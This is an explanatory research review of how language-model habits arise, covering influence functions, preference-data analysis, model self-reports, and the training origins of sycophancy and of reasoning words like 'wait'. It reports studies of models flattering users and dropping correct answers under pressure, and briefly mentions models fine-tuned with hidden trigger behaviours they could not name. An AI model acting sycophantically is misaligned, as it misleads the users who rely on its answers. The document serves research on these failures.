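gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the standard gradient is only 1% as large. Using the log-odds gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document greatly improved the results. In a separate test on real facts, the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. The changes increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, so they also helped to find documents that mattered causally.

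Both problems are likely to affect the study of habits. Thousands of reasoning traces may contain "Wait", and a model that has learned the habit thoroughly may assign the word a high probability. If an older influence method fails to identify those traces, that is weak evidence that they were unimportant.

What researchers trace also affects which examples they find. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues, who found that tracing the loss on a response tends to bring up examples related to the prompt's topic, while tracing an internal measure of the trait being studied finds relevant examples more directly. For a flattering response about a tax return, tracing the loss might return documents about tax, while tracing an internal sycophancy direction might return examples of flattery.

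### Preference data

When the suspected source is preference data, each training example is a comparison between two responses. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. The behaviour b is the reward model's loss on a small set of comparisons where the correct choice is known, such as a concise response over a padded one. Training comparisons that increase this loss are likely to contain the bias that the set tests for.

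To test the method, the researchers changed some of the labels in HH-RLHF to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. The influence scores helped to find the changed labels. The method can therefore find a bias that researchers already suspect, but someone must first write comparisons that expose it. It also traces only the reward model, and the experiments with Claude 2 showed that a bias in the reward doesn't always make the corresponding behaviour more common in the language model.

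*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looks for preferences that nobody specified in advance, whereas Sharma and colleagues started from a fixed list of features. The newer method represents the difference between two responses as a list of numbers and trains a small network to break these differences into a limited set of features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates which features predict the raters' choices.

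Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what could be predicted about people's choices. Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while HH-RLHF raters disliked them. Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, even refusals of harmful requests. These are associations, but the researchers also relabelled the harmful choices and trained a model on the corrected data. That model was much safer and no worse overall, which is good evidence that training on the original votes makes a model less safe.

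### Asking the model

It would take much less work to ask a model where its habits came from. There is some evidence that models can describe habits they have learned. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in questions about money. The training examples contained only the choices, without describing them as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as bold. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure.

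Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters relative to quiet surroundings. Because the preferences were random, a model could not work them out from common sense. The models still reported them with some accuracy, and further training made their reports more accurate.

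Other results show limits to what models can report about themselves. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers would, so they gave no sign of special access to its own workings. Some of the models fine-tuned by Betley and colleagues had learned to behave differently when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had such a rule, but they could not normally state the trigger.

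A model's correct description of its own habit is useful because a researcher can check it by measuring the model's behaviour, but it is not evidence of what caused the habit. A model that describes itself as bold would probably do so whether it had learned to take risks from examples or from a reward. Training changes the weights but does not store a record of which example made which change.

An assistant that says it agrees with users because of RLHF may be repeating articles about RLHF from its training data. To test such explanations, a researcher could train the same habit into two copies of a model, one through supervised fine-tuning and the other through a reward, until both showed it equally often. The researcher would then ask each copy how it acquired the habit, without suggesting an answer. The explanations would count as evidence about the cause only if they reliably distinguished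 the two copies.

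## Where the habit of agreeing with the user comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is an argument in four steps.

1. When a user is wrong, raters choose the agreeing response over the correction often enough to matter.
2. The reward model learns this preference.
3. Training the language model against that reward makes agreement more common.
4. Preference training is therefore the main cause of sycophancy.

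Some evidence supports each of the first three statements. Raters slightly favour unwarranted agreement in some datasets, public reward models score it above correction on roughly a third of prompts, and the covariance theorem predicts that optimisation will usually amplify it on those prompts. But the conclusion also requires sycophancy to be much rarer before preference training than after it. If a model agreed with mistaken users 60% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 62% after preference training, all three statements could be true and most of the habit would still have a source other than preference training.

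Researchers have disagreed for years about where language models get the habit of agreeing with the user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the history in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They report that Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pre-trained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion weights, but found that fine-tuning on instructions increased it. When a blogger known as nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models that year, however, the models showed little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

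### Scores at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues tested the missing premise by running three published benchmarks on every major checkpoint of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user argues against it. In the Perez benchmark, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two positions in philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. ELEPHANT mainly contains requests for personal advice, and a language model judges whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

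| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
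| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but lowered it in four others, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

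This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these three families. The 92% figure slightly overstates the case on the Perez benchmark because a neutral model would score about 50%. If we count only agreement above that level, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% as much as the preference-trained model. Olmo 3's largest rise on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage. The Olmo team used a language model to grade general chat at that stage, so the judge's preferences may have contributed, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

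The earlier stages had different effects on different benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points, the largest increase in the table. On SycEval, however, every base model scored higher than its fine-tuned version. SmolLM3's score fell to 24.5% after mid-training, then rose to 53.4% after fine-tuning. The base models' scores are the least certain because these models received a different prompt format and often wrote malformed responses, which the researchers filtered out.

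Biased ratings may still be harmful even if the score stays flat, because unbiased ratings might have reduced the habit of agreeing with the user, as the ideal judge did in the Claude 2 experiment.

### The sycophancy direction in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the habit in the training data. They used 450 items from the Perez benchmark to find a sycophancy direction in each finished model, then scored samples from each training dataset along that direction. A score of zero is the average for that model's data.

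Neither fine-tuning data nor preference data scored consistently higher for sycophancy. For SmolLM3, both averaged 0.025. For Olmo 3, fine-tuning data averaged 0.052 and preference data 0.066, while for Tülu 3 the averages were 0.014 and 0.001. But SmolLM3 was trained on about 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, Olmo 3 on about 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on about 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning probably exposes a model to the most sycophantic material.

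They caution that these scores don't prove a cause. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun" and to describe named people, so the direction may partly measure tone. The direction also controlled sycophancy unevenly. Subtracting it from Olmo 3's activations lowered a judge's sycophancy rating from 27.2 to 16.2 out of 100, but adding it raised the rating only to 28.0.

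The comparison of volumes is also of limited use because preference optimisation depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Two responses with modest sycophancy scores can still make a model more sycophantic if the chosen one scores higher, as it did on average in all three families.

### Firm answers and strong suggestions

A model can change its answer because the user's claim affected it strongly or because it was unsure to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated these two causes in 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read each option's probability directly, and defined three quantities.

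- The **gap** is log(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer).
- The **push** is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it.
- A **flip** occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The gap between their log probabilities is log 3, or 1.10. After the user adds "I think the answer is B", the probabilities change to 30% for C and 50% for B. The gap is now −0.51, a push of 1.61 toward B, and the model's most likely answer changes from C to B.

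A firmer model might start with 96% for C and 2% for B, a gap of 3.87. The same push reduces the gap to 2.26, so C is still nearly ten times as likely as B and the model still answers C. A researcher who counted only changed answers would call the firmer model more resistant, although the suggestion reduced the gap by the same amount in both models.

Post-training made the models much firmer. It multiplied the typical lead of their top answer over the second-most-likely one by between 2 and 20, while accuracy changed far less. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), which covers 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights, reached a similar conclusion: instruction tuning improves resistance mainly by strengthening a model's initial preference for the truth. Overall, though, tuning can make small models easier to mislead, while it usually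 makes large ones harder to mislead.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy covers two behaviours that seem to have different origins. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt before it answers, or it may give an answer and then abandon it when the user objects.

Yao and colleagues studied deference by varying who made a claim and how forcefully. Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's statement usually influenced the model more than a statement from a stranger described as almost always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets and checked whether the same claim had more influence on both the base model and the finished model trained from it. It did in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference comes from pre-training.

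The ranking may come from pre-training, but much of the strength of the deference does not. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") made a model more likely to choose it. Attributing the answer to a professor or the user multiplied the odds of choosing it by a further 2.7 or so in the base models, but by roughly 7 to 55 in the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The Llama 3.1 lineage changed little. Post-training therefore greatly strengthened deference in three lineages, although counting changed answers often missed this because the finished models also held their own answers more firmly.

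To test the other behaviour, the researchers let a model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could measure this in only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never abandoned the fifth of those answers they held most firmly. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth.

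The habit of agreeing with the user was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave in to the user most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. The study doesn't identify which fine-tuning examples taught the models to give in. They may have learned it from conversations in which the user rightly corrects the assistant. A model that imitates the assistant's replies could learn to accept corrections without learning to check them.

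Base models and assistants differ less clearly when the objection names an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models changed their answers to 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Placing the same sentence before the question changed 12–52% of their answers. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time, and the post-trained Qwen2.5 resisted better than its base model when it was confident in its answer. All these results come from single-letter answers, so they may not apply to models that reason before answering.

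### Conflicting results for base models

The base models in Yang and colleagues' SycEval tests dropped 59–78% of their correct answers, while those in the study by Yao and colleagues rarely gave in to a plain objection. The challenges were very different, since SycEval's rebuttals escalate to detailed justifications and citations, which give a model new text to follow as well as an objection. Yang and colleagues also used written answers and had another model judge them. Both results can be right if base models are easily swayed by an argument but not by a plain objection.

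Another apparent conflict probably comes from a misreading of the label "Base". *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models dropped 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers after a mild challenge. Yao and colleagues cite this as a finding about base models, but the paper uses "Base" for models without its steering intervention. The sample replies also include "You are correct to question me! My apologies.", which is how a trained assistant writes, so these figures are weak evidence about pre-training.

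The results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) are harder to explain. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice prompts, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier answer from the assistant. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the cued answer on fewer than 5 questions for every 100 on which the finished assistant did. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model switched more often. In OLMo 2, the switching rate on questions the model could answer correctly without a cue rose from 5.3% before fine-tuning to 57.7% after it.

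Yao and colleagues suggest that their measure detects deference in base models that a count of flips would miss. This explains only part of the conflict, because in their data, base models flipped more often than finished assistants when a plain suggestion came before the question. The two studies conflict even though they share four model families.

The choice of cues may explain some of the difference. Only one of the seven was a direct suggestion from the user. The finished OLMo 2 followed another cue, a fake earlier answer, about 99% of the time, which must have raised its overall rate of following cues. The direct suggestion was the only cue to leave a clear trace in the base models' activations, which fits the idea that they register such claims. Testing the same suggestion with both sets of prompts would show how much of the difference remains.

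In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) place the origin much earlier, near the start of pre-training. They had checkpoints of Olmo 3 write as sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters, and used the results to look for a direction in each checkpoint's activations that represents sycophancy. They extracted a usable direction after 0.22% of pre-training, and adding it to the finished assistant's activations made it more sycophantic.

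This shows that a model can represent sycophancy long before post-training, but not that it behaves sycophantically unprompted. The finding is therefore compatible with a base model that almost never gives in to the user, and with the idea that post-training amplifies something the base model can already do.

### A rise without a preference for agreement

The best evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. They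 did not test a base model, so we can't tell how much of the 12% came from supervised fine-tuning.

The increase came mainly from the part of the preference data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its starting level. The prompts and responses were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from which responses were marked as chosen.

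Yet the chosen responses did not appear more agreeable than the rejected ones. A language model found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the habit of agreeing either, which suggests that many examples each contributed a little.

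The researchers trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers and found that the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). They conclude that DPO transfers the difference between the teachers, even when no single example shows it. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

Another explanation is that the student learned to follow instructions more readily. Larger teachers were often both more capable and more sycophantic, and swapping the labels reversed both differences. Six of the 11 challenges also contain an order, such as "Correct yourself immediately." A model that follows instructions more readily might comply with these orders without having learned to agree with users in general. Comparing equally capable teachers with different rates of sycophancy would help separate these explanations.

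Either way, the result supports only part of the usual argument. Preference optimisation amplified a difference between chosen and rejected responses, as expected from step 3, but this did not require a human preference for agreement. The developers had selected the larger model's responses because they expected them to be better.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. DPO multiplied Olmo 3's odds of giving in to the user by about 3.5 in the experiment by Blank and colleagues, but by only 1.15 on SycEval. Even before DPO, the model changed most of its answers in response to SycEval's longer arguments. SycEval's questions also required written solutions. We don't know whether these differences explain the gap.

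The studies agree more closely on Tülu 3. All three that tested its released checkpoints found that DPO reduced the tendency to abandon a correct answer, either slightly or clearly. For the preference data, its developers had a language model judge responses from a pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with the Qwen pairs and repeated DPO, the model abandoned correct answers more than twice as often as it had after fine-tuning alone. The choice of preference data therefore seems to matter more than whether a model goes through preference training.

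### Small open models and live user ratings

The models in these stage-by-stage comparisons have 3 to 8 billion weights, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. De Marez and colleagues found that the effect of instruction tuning can reverse with model size. The developers also relied mostly on offline preference methods, in which the model learns from pairs of responses collected in advance. Language models wrote or judged many of those pairs.

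OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, used real users' ratings as a reward. The open-model results show that sycophancy can be common before preference training, but we cannot tell from them whether such ratings later made a commercial model more sycophantic, so OpenAI's account remains plausible.

Human preferences may also have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models generated a sizable share of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already gone through preference training. If a teacher model learned to flatter from its raters, a student model trained on its responses could learn the same habit, which would first appear in the student's checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on responses the teacher generated before its preference training and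 one on responses it generated afterwards.

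## Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning habits

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model had learned to re-check its work without any fine-tuning on examples of re-checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained this model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple layout. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses became much longer.

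R1-Zero also began to stop partway through its working. In one algebra problem it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then returned to the original equation. DeepSeek counted how often R1-Zero used ten words that suggest re-checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many uses as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically".

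This could mean three different things:

- The model started to use a word that the base model did not use.
- The model started to do something that the base model could not do, such as returning to a finished step and correcting it.
- The model started to do something familiar at better moments.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can re-check a step without writing "wait", and can write "wait" without re-checking anything.

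DeepSeek's account leaves unclear which of these happened. The company acknowledges that its base model's training data already included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models, and outsiders cannot search that data. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. Use of "wait" surged at about the same time, so the surge may be partly due to the higher limit rather than a spontaneous discovery.

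### Where the word "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated where open models' use of the word "wait" comes from. They had each model solve problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and counted "wait" in all its spellings. They treated a model as not using the word if "wait" appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that wrote "wait" afterwards | Median per 1,000 tokens |
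|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training of a base that already used it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 zero-RL runs, but 17 of the models still almost never wrote "wait", and they did not start writing "hmm" or "hold on" instead.

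A model can become good at these problems while almost never writing "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same base on reasoning traces solved 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, which would be about 7,700 times in the same amount of text.

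OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the only fine-tuned model that did not adopt "wait", and it often began sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. We would expect this if a student model copies whichever phrases its teacher uses.

Olmo 3 has the most complete history. It wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pre-training, 4.03 times after mid-training and 4.94 times as a finished base model. Supervised fine-tuning then left the rate almost unchanged. The habit therefore began at mid-training, when the Olmo team added reasoning traces to the data, rather than with the later fine-tuning on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The timing doesn't prove that the mid-training traces caused it, since other material changed at the same stage and Kou and colleagues did not repeat mid-training without the traces.

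General-Reasoner, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the exception among the zero-RL runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences where the model corrected itself. Kou and colleagues suspect the word was latent in this base model, because Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data contained reasoning traces.

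Another experiment with the same base model makes it less likely that the exception was a fluke. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. On AIME problems, "Wait" rose from about 0.3 to 5.7 uses per response. Responses also doubled in length, so the rate per 1,000 tokens rose less, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", which sounds much more like a reasoning trace than a textbook. This fits the idea that the base model had already learned a trace-like style but rarely used it.

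Yet Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and the frequency of "wait" stayed at 0.03 per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. The training recipe must matter as well as the base model, unless the harder AIME problems account for the difference.

R1-Zero may be another case of a latent word. Its base model had seen reasoning traces, and "wait" became common only late in a very long run. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning runs on models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results don't rule out that training at DeepSeek's scale introduces the word.

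### How one company's style spread

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Before DeepSeek trained R1, the model it intended for users, it had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

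DeepSeek did this mainly to make a better product. It believed that users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The company says these vivid patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show human-like intelligence. It also warns that the patterns may lead users to trust the model too much.

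DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced coding performance, but the company kept it because people prefer readable text. A developer's beliefs about what users like can therefore shape a model's reasoning as well as its final answers, even when no user has rated that reasoning.

The style then passed to other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples and released them. Kou and colleagues found about 4.8 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in the version based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning to make that model, so its use of "wait" is not a sign that it was itself trained with reinforcement learning. It inherited a style that annotators had edited and reinforcement learning had shaped in another model.

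### Multiplying or erasing the word

When a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less frequent. Its rate rose from 5.07 to 12.68 per 1,000 tokens in the released RL-Zero version of Olmo 3, and from 4.95 to 6.62 in Xiaomi's MiMo. But when Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base with their own GRPO recipe, which had no KL penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times the base model's after 400 steps. In the same comparison, the released recipe raised it to 1.58 times the base rate.

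Olmo 3 also began to use "wait" differently. The share of uses written with a comma, as "Wait,", fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as phrases such as "Wait no" became more common. Sentences that opened with the word shrank from about 12 words to 6. The reward probably wasn't designed to discourage the comma. The change may have spread because it accompanied successful solutions, or it may be chance drift in a single training run.

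Kou and colleagues then trained the habit into a model to see whether it would survive reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in more than three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

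The length limit probably doesn't fully explain why "wait" disappeared. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter solutions. But "wait" also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. In another version, they replaced "Wait," with the neutral opening "Next,", and reinforcement learning removed 88% of these openings too. Training may therefore have been discarding much of the imitated style, not just the re-checking. Perhaps a model this small had copied "Wait," without learning to make a useful check after it.

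This result fits the covariance theorem, under which a reward can make a pattern rarer if responses containing it succeed less often. The result also means an earlier training stage can introduce a habit that leaves no trace in the finished model.

### Whether "wait" follows a mistake

Expressions like "wait" could become more common without becoming more useful, so Kou and colleagues tested when models write them. They took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They then had the models continue both versions and checked whether they wrote "wait" or a similar expression within two sentences.

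The Olmo 3 base wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL-Zero training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The researchers measured how well the word separated the two cases with a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A word that appeared equally often in both cases would have a d′ of 0. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. For any expression of this kind, including "hmm" and "actually", it rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

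The researchers had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the timing of an existing habit in this model. In versions of Olmo 3 that had first gone through supervised and preference training, reinforcement learning changed the timing much less.

"Wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. At these rates, if one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 24% after RL-Zero training. Most would follow a correct step because correct steps are much more common. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, and a model might respond differently to a bad choice of method.

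Counting the word "wait" misses re-checks that are phrased differently. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a study that found self-reflection at epoch 0, the start of training, which suggests that some base models already re-check their work. To measure this behaviour at scale, researchers often ask a language model to label it, but this method can fail badly.

Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with the consensus of human experts on whether each of 60 sentences from Olmo 3 revised something, for instance by changing a value or restarting a calculation. They weighted the results to estimate overall rates.

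| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions in the base model | Revisions after RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First automated judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second automated judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge's labels imply that reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision, but the experts' labels show a large rise. That judge also found twenty times as many revisions in the base model as the experts did, so claims that base models already re-check their work could be inflated. Sixty sentences are too few to estimate the true rates precisely, but the experts' labels suggest that the Olmo 3 base model often wrote "wait" without revising anything, and that revision was rare until reinforcement learning made it more common.

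### Familiar behaviours at better moments

If a base model can already check, backtrack and set subgoals, it should reason much better once something triggers each of these at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), using nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it. Four of the thinking models were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning, and four were distilled from DeepSeek R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

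The researchers built a hybrid of the two models in each pair.

1. They recorded the thinking model's activations for each sentence of its reasoning and trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds.
2. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would push it towards the thinking model's next token.
3. They let the base model write a solution while the thinking model processed the same text. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, the thinking model's activations indicated which kind of reasoning to use, and the researchers added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

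The base model still produced every token. Venhoff and colleagues call the method constructive model diffing, because it tries to rebuild the difference between two models from a few parts that people can interpret. Their measure of success is

share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

A share of 0% means the added directions did not help, and 100% means the hybrid matched the thinking model. The table shows three thinking models built on Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and is easier than MATH-500.

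| Thinking model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1 distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1 distillation | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

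Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B, because the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

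The choice of behaviour and its timing both mattered. In tests on two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. Applying the learned directions at random positions also made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, while the larger one recovered 28% of the gap.

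The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap, but only 49% to 60% on the two harder tests for the two larger reinforcement learning models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. The rest of the gap may come from behaviours the base model lacks, or from differences that a few directions cannot capture.

The low figure for distillation also has more than one possible explanation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding directions may work less well for distilled models. They trained the directions to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens, and distilled models use words picked up from their teacher, such as "wait", that the Qwen2.5 base hardly uses. Some of the apparent difference in reasoning could therefore be a difference in wording. Researchers could help separate the two by comparing a distilled model with another trained on the same traces rewritten in the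 base model's usual style.

### How few choices make the difference

Zhang and colleagues used a more direct method on 120 AIME problems. Their base model solved 10.0% of them on average in a single attempt, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but whenever the two models had different most likely next tokens, they inserted the trained model's. This affected about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gap between the two models.

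Making the base model start with "Alright" and then write the rest unaided raised accuracy to 13.2%, recovering a surprising 35% of the gap. "Alright" probably appeared at the start of careful worked solutions in the training data, so it leads the base model to continue in that style rather than teaching it any mathematics. If so, part of what reinforcement learning added was a more reliable way to start.

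The later choices contributed more than the opening, adding a further 5.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit with fixed rules that inserted words such as "Wait". The trained model's advantage therefore did not come just from using such words more often, which agrees with the evidence from Open-Reasoner-Zero.

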